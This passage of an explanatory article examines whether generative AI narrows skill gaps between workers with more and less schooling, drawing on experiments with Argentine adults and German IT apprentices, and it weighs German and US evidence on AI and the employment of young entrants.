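But everyone in that experiment had been to university, including the people who got low grades on the writing task. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, a working paper from Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) compared 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 with different amounts of education. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further degree, and the more educated group had completed more than half. Each person had to answer an email from an imaginary boss by working out what was wrong with a business, such as a cafeteria,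 and proposing a solution.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. An assistant based on GPT-4.1 raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the other group's by 0.834, which cut the gap by about three quarters, to 0.139. Everyone then answered questions about the task without AI, and people in the less educated group who had used it still trailed by 0.200. AI therefore narrowed the gap in what people could produce more than the gap in what they could do alone.

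The apprentices' experiment found no such narrowing, perhaps because its participants were more alike: all of them had got an IT apprenticeship and nearly finished it. A firm that hires someone with a lower school-leaving certificate has probably seen some other sign of talent, such as a home-built server or a good trial week. Cruces and colleagues recruited participants outside firms because hiring filters out much of the difference that schooling makes.

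The German experiment may also have been too small to detect the narrowing. The two Argentine groups' gains differed by 0.408 standard deviations, and the smallest difference the German experiment could reliably detect between two halves of its sample was slightly larger, at 0.43. On a task that only one branch did, it would have missed a difference as large as the Argentine one more than half the time. Its result is therefore weak evidence that schooling makes no difference to the gains.

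AI does not always help weaker workers most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers got most of the benefit. They also cite an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped those whose businesses were doing well and hurt the others.

### Narrowing one gap while widening another

AI can narrow the gap between people with more and less schooling while widening the gap between people who use AI well and those who use it poorly. The table illustrates this with invented scores for four equal-sized groups.

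| Schooling | AI literacy | Score without AI | Score with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | High | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| More | Low | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Less | High | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| Less | Low | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Without AI, apprentices with more schooling score 20 points higher than those with less, and AI literacy makes no difference. With AI, the schooling gap falls to 5 points, since ChatGPT makes up for much of what the less schooled lack. But apprentices with high AI literacy score 15 points higher than those with low AI literacy.

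How far the schooling gap narrows also depends on who has AI skills. If 80% of people with more schooling had high AI literacy, but only 20% of those with less, the averages with AI would be 77 and 63, a gap of 14 points instead of 5.

The Argentine experiment found signs of such an overlap. More educated users gave the assistant more specific and better organised instructions, while less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to copy its text in full. Differences in how people used the assistant accounted for about half of the variation in their scores, but this is a correlation, and people who used it well may simply have been better at the task.

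In Anand and Idan's experiment, beginners gained more than advanced students only if they were good at working with AI. For the apprentices, the evidence fits a widening gap between those with higher and lower AI literacy, provided that the more literate half didn't start out behind. It doesn't show a narrowing gap between apprentices with different schooling, because their gains were similar, which would leave any earlier lead about the same.

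### Many users, few lessons

Although 84% of the apprentices used AI at vocational school and 77% in their firm, only 16% said the school taught them how to use it. Some of the others may have learned from colleagues at their firm, but firms and schools seem to coordinate little. In an IW survey of company trainers, 13.6% of those in wholesale and retail, 15.8% in the metal and electrical industry and 29.8% in social services reported agreements with other places of training, such as the vocational school.

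BIBB concludes from the results that it is important to deliberately teach apprentices to use AI competently and reflectively. This is sensible, since most apprentices will use AI anyway and a mistake in a real migration can be expensive. The evidence that teaching would also raise their gains is indirect. It consists of a correlation among apprentices and experiments on judges, law students and retail employees, in which some training helped and some guidance did harm.

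The possible benefit of a course is also limited. If the more literate half of apprentices gained 35 points from ChatGPT and the other half gained 25, the average gain would be 30. A course that completely closed that gap would raise the average to 35. Those 5 extra points would be worth having if the course took an afternoon, but they are far fewer than the 30 from access to ChatGPT alone.

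## What does the result imply for the jobs of young workers?

A technician who can do part of an engineer's work with ChatGPT may get a better job, but the same software may let a firm employ fewer technicians. Brosch and colleagues measured how well apprentices did a few tasks in a classroom, and the apprentices' jobs also depend on employers and customers. In the occupations where AI could do or speed up the largest share of the work, employment of young people has fallen behind that in other occupations. The gap is large in the United States and so far small in Germany, and economists don't yet know how much of it AI has caused.

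### The hopeful argument

David Autor made the best-known optimistic case in a 2024 paper, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*. In Autor's account, computers took over much of the routine office and factory work that used to give people without degrees a decent income. They also made professionals more valuable, because doctors, lawyers and engineers could get information faster but still had to decide what to do in each case. Such experts are scarce and therefore expensive. Autor argues that AI could help people with less training make some of these decisions themselves.

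One of Autor's examples is the nurse practitioner, an American nurse with extra training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs, which used to be work for doctors. That change required new training and new rules on what nurses may do, and AI didn't cause it. Autor thinks AI could make similar changes possible in other fields.

Autor presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. It also depends on people knowing the basics, since a chatbot doesn't make it safe for someone with no medical training to treat patients. Final-year apprentices know the basics of their field, and their gains on the advanced tasks support the first step of the argument, that AI helps people with solid vocational training do better at work normally left to experts.

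### From a better score to a better job

For apprentices to get better jobs out of this, several other things have to go right, and the experiment tested none of them:

- Employers have to give technicians some of the engineers' work.
- Customers have to accept this, as do any rules on who may do the work.
- Someone has to be able to check the quality.
- Firms have to prefer a technician with AI to AI on its own.
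- Firms must not respond to the time saved by hiring fewer technicians.

An ifo survey of German companies, reported by Ludwig Burger of Reuters in June 2026, provides some evidence on the first point. Close to 20% of the companies that use AI found it easy to replace employees who have degrees with AI-supported staff who don't. About 15% found it easy to replace experienced employees with less experienced ones who use AI. According to osna.fm's *AI Adoption Sees Companies Replacing Skilled Workforce With Less Qualified, Tech-Assisted Staff*, 54.5% of the surveyed companies used AI, so the 20% amount to roughly one in nine of all the companies surveyed.

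That gives people with apprenticeships a real but limited opportunity. The companies rated how easy the switch would be, so we can't tell from their answers how many have switched. Retailers and wholesalers were the most ready to switch, so the answers may be weak evidence about IT departments.

The cost of checking a technician's work can cancel the savings from using AI. In the invented example from the start, a task costs €120 if the engineer does it and €90 if the technician does it with AI (three hours at €30). If the engineer must spend an hour checking the technician's work, at €60, the total rises to €150 and the firm is better off leaving the task with the engineer. The firm saves money only if checking takes less than half an hour. An apprentice whose migration plan is good but unreliable could therefore score well in the experiment and still not get the work.

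Even if the firm does reassign the task, the technician may not earn more. If nobody had to check the technician's work, the firm would save money at any wage below €40 an hour, because three hours at €40 cost as much as the engineer. With a technician's wage at €30, the firm and the technician could split up to €10 an hour. If very few technicians could do the task, one who could might ask for most of that money. But if every technician with a ChatGPT account can do it, the firm can find someone else at €30. Autor and Thompson describe the same risk to wages.

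Firms will also compare the technician with AI working alone, so the technician has to add something the model lacks.

### Do workers take on other people's tasks?

OpenAI has the most data on whether people use AI for work outside their occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, July 2026) analyzes more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from users in the United States. The users worked in eight fields, including sales, design and engineering, and had stated their role when signing up for ChatGPT Business, the version for companies. ChatGPT matched each message to one activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do.

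Most messages (61.5%) were about generic work such as writing emails, while 21.8% were about the user's own occupation and 16.8% were about a different one. Among the non-generic messages, 43.5% were about a different occupation.

That share is a share of messages, and it can be much larger than the share of people's work that falls outside their occupation, because people tend to ask for help with what they don't know. If a marketer spends 5% of her time on code and the rest on marketing, but asks ChatGPT ten questions about each, half of her messages are about another occupation. In Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026), the researchers say they can't tell whether AI creates new work across occupations or helps people with duties they already had. They didn't measure the quality of the work or any effect on hiring.

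In September, OpenAI followed up with data on whether people stick with such tasks. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million messages from April to July 2026 and tracked about 6,200 workers over those months, according to 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Tasks from other occupations that a worker had already tried rose from 13.1% of their AI-assisted work in April to 20.5% in May, 24.0% in June and 25.9% in July.

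Some of this increase is automatic, because the list of tasks someone has tried can only get longer. Even people whose habits never changed would probably show a steep rise that then levels off. The monthly increases followed this pattern, shrinking from 7.4 points to 3.5 and then 1.9.

How often people return to a task is a better measure. Workers who used AI for a task from another occupation one month had a 23.6% chance of using it for the same task the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't. So a first attempt predicts further ones, but about three quarters of those who had used AI for a task didn't return to it the following month, perhaps because it was a one-off or the result was poor.

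OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) suggests that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and analysed its own customers' messages, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its figures also cover only people whose employers pay for ChatGPT and who stated their role. They mostly describe sideways moves, such as a designer writing advertising copy. Autor's argument depends on upward moves, in which people without a degree take on work that used to require one, but the published figures aren't broken down by education or age.

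People in other occupations may also take over work from IT staff. Engineering tasks made up 7.4% of the messages from users in other fields, and fixing problems with computer applications was among the three most common engineering tasks in all seven of those fields. A salesperson who used to call the IT department may now ask ChatGPT first. Young system integrators typically fix such problems, so AI could widen the salesperson's range of tasks by taking work away from these integrators.

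There is less evidence from entry-level IT work itself. The workers surveyed by Zisler and Backes-Gellner said their jobs had shifted toward more complex core tasks. *Employees Use AI*, a survey by the Mannheim economics institute ZEW, similarly found that German employees who are increasing their use of AI report more complex job requirements. But people in complex jobs may have more reason to use AI. Both surveys also cover only people who have a job. If firms now hire fewer beginners and give each of them harder work, the surveys would show beginners doing more complex tasks but miss those who weren't hired.

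### How better workers can mean fewer jobs

The number of technicians a firm needs depends on how much work there is and how much each of them gets through:

technicians needed = (jobs × hours per job + hours taken over from engineers) / hours per technician

A hypothetical IT firm does 500 routine jobs a month for its customers. Each job takes a technician three hours, and each technician works 150 hours a month, so the firm needs ten technicians. AI then cuts the time per job to two hours, so a technician can do 75 jobs a month instead of 50. The table shows what may happen next. All the numbers are invented.

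| | Jobs per month | Hours per job | Hours taken over from engineers | Technicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| With AI, same demand | 500 | 2 | 0 | 6.7 |
| With AI, 50% more demand | 750 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| With AI, same demand, some engineers' work | 500 | 2 | 500 | 10 |
| With AI, 50% more demand, some engineers' work | 750 | 2 | 500 | 13.3 |

Technicians are equally productive at routine jobs in all four rows with AI, but the number of technicians the firm needs ranges from seven to thirteen. A large treatment effect on performance is therefore compatible with either more jobs or fewer.

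Demand may grow because the work gets cheaper. If the firm passes all its labour savings on to customers, its price falls by a third. If orders then rise by 50%, customers spend as much in total as before (1.5 × 2/3 = 1). So routine work supports more technicians than before only if lower prices lead customers to spend more on it in total. That is plausible for software, since many small firms would like programs they can't afford, but less so for password resets. If the firm doesn't lower its prices, customers have no new reason to order more.

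The fourth row is closest to what Autor hopes for. AI makes the old work faster, and technicians fill the time with more advanced tasks. The firm employs as many technicians as before, and their jobs get better. But they take those 500 hours of work from engineers, so the firm may need fewer engineers. Task expansion could then help young technicians at the expense of other young workers, most likely graduates who would have started as engineers.

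A firm that needs fewer people can usually hire fewer replacements instead of dismissing anyone. Suppose two of a firm's ten technicians leave in an average year and the firm normally replaces both. To shrink to nine, it hires one person instead of two, so its employment falls by 10% but its openings fall by half. To shrink to eight, it hires nobody that year. Apprentices about to finish their training would therefore notice the change long before it showed up in total employment.

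### Young workers in Germany

The ifo Institute reports roughly this pattern for Germany. *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), its press release on a new early indicator from November, compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. In highly exposed occupations, the number of young beginners with jobs is shrinking, although total employment has held steady. Clemens Fuest, ifo's president, says in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) that there is no sign so far of broad job losses, but that beginners are the first to feel the change.

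The press release's title attributes a "strong effect" to AI. A comparison of occupations by itself can't establish this, because occupations more exposed to AI may differ in other ways, such as how much a weak economy affects them.

Researchers at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), which belongs to Germany's Federal Employment Agency, looked at the weak economy as well and reached a milder conclusion. IAB's *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) covers full-time employment since 2022 and compares its growth in more and less exposed occupations:

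| Age | Growth in highly exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones |
|---|---|
| 20 to 29 | 1.2 percentage points lower |
| 30 to 39 | almost 6 points higher |
| 40 to 64 | about 5 points higher |

The link between AI exposure and employment among people in their twenties is not statistically significant, but it has been getting stronger. The economy seems to matter more. Between 2022 and 2025, employment of young people fell by 4.2% in occupations in struggling sectors, and IAB researcher Oliver Schlenker thinks AI has played a fairly minor role by comparison.

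However, the 1.2 points may understate how far the young have fallen behind. Exposed occupations did well among older workers, so relative to people in their thirties, the young did about 7 points worse. Part of this gap could be due to ageing, since someone hired at 28 in 2022 moved into the older group two years later. But the gap could also mean that firms in growing occupations prefer people with experience.

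The age range also matters, because someone who is 29 may have been working for ten years. If beginners made up a quarter of people in their twenties and were the only ones affected, a shortfall of about 5 points among them would appear as 1.2 points for the whole group. That may be one reason ifo's researchers sound more worried than IAB's.

The part of the IAB analysis most relevant to apprentices covers occupations that people usually enter without a degree. These are less exposed to AI on average than graduate occupations, but among them, higher exposure goes with falling employment for people in their twenties. The same is true in manufacturing. If AI were already moving graduates' work to people with apprenticeships on a large scale, one would expect the opposite. IAB calls this only a possible warning sign, and it applies to non-graduate occupations as a group, so IT specialists could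 be doing better than the rest.

Research at the Kiel Institute also gives some reason for concern. idw's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026), a press release on that research, lists software developers among the occupations most exposed to AI. It reports that AI progress over the past decade had little or no effect on total employment, but that AI for translating and editing text mainly hurt middle-skilled workers. Much of that decade came before ChatGPT, so the tools were often narrower than the one the apprentices used.

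Employers rarely cite AI as a reason for not hiring beginners. In ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), a survey with the job platform Stepstone, 29% of German HR managers said they were not currently hiring any beginners. Only 4% of those managers gave AI and automation as a reason, which is about 1% of all managers surveyed. Christina Langer, who co-wrote the study of the apprentices and also works for Stepstone, said AI alone can't explain the difficulties of starting a career.

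But 38% of the managers who hire no beginners said they didn't need staff, and AI could be part of the reason. In the invented example, the firm has no vacancies because it gets the same 500 jobs done with fewer technicians. Its HR manager could truthfully answer "no need for staff" without thinking of AI. The 4% is therefore better read as a lower limit on AI's share than as an estimate of it.

In the ifo Institute's *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* (2025), 27.1% of firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, and 5.2% expected it to create extra jobs. Firms that expected cuts thought they would lose about 8% of their jobs on average. If all firms were the same size, the cuts would amount to about 2% of employment over five years. A loss of that size would be hardly noticeable if it were spread across the workforce, but a large part of it could fall on beginners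 if firms cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records from ADP, a company that handles wages for many American employers. The records show who works in which occupation each month. In the November 2025 version, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations.

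Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated the study in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They report that the gap had reached 19% by June, up from 15% in July 2025 on the same measure. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists see no widespread job losses across the economy.

A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of the young workers lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is the difference between where employment is and where it would be if it had grown by 10% as well:

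1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

Nearly half of the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations comes from growth in the less exposed ones. If young people who would once have become programmers went into nursing instead, they would lower employment in the first group and raise it in the second, so each of them would count twice in the gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left or lost their jobs. This fits the example of the firm that stops replacing technicians who leave.

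The evidence that AI is to blame is fairly good. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the theory that expensive credit made firms stop hiring. It remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so the end of the tech industry's hiring boom doesn't fully explain it. Employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it more to support their own work.

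But the authors stress that they are describing patterns and can't yet say how much AI contributed. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, so part of it may reflect a weaker overall market for graduates. Some of the differences began before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the exact method.

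The American and German figures are hard to compare. The American ones cover a narrower age group and a period at least six months longer, and Germany's economy was weak throughout. Apprenticeships are also much rarer in America, so young Americans in exposed jobs are more often graduates. The 19% is therefore a poor forecast for German apprentices, who might even benefit if firms replace some graduates with them.

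So far, the change in the United States has affected employment more than basic pay. German companies that use AI expect it to lower wages, above all for people with less than five years' experience, according to the OECD's *German Companies Anticipate AI-Driven Wage Declines* (2026), an AI-written summary of ifo surveys. These are only expectations, but they conflict with the hope that AI will make beginners more valuable.

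The American data are also relevant to what apprentices learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from working with experienced colleagues.

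German apprentices learn codified knowledge mostly at school and tacit knowledge mostly in the firm. In the experiment, ChatGPT raised scores most on the exam-level task, and written exams mainly test codified knowledge. If the American pattern holds in Germany, apprentices may stay employable because of what they learn in the firm, such as how to find out what a customer needs or why the last migration went wrong. Firms can pass on this knowledge only if they keep taking on beginners.
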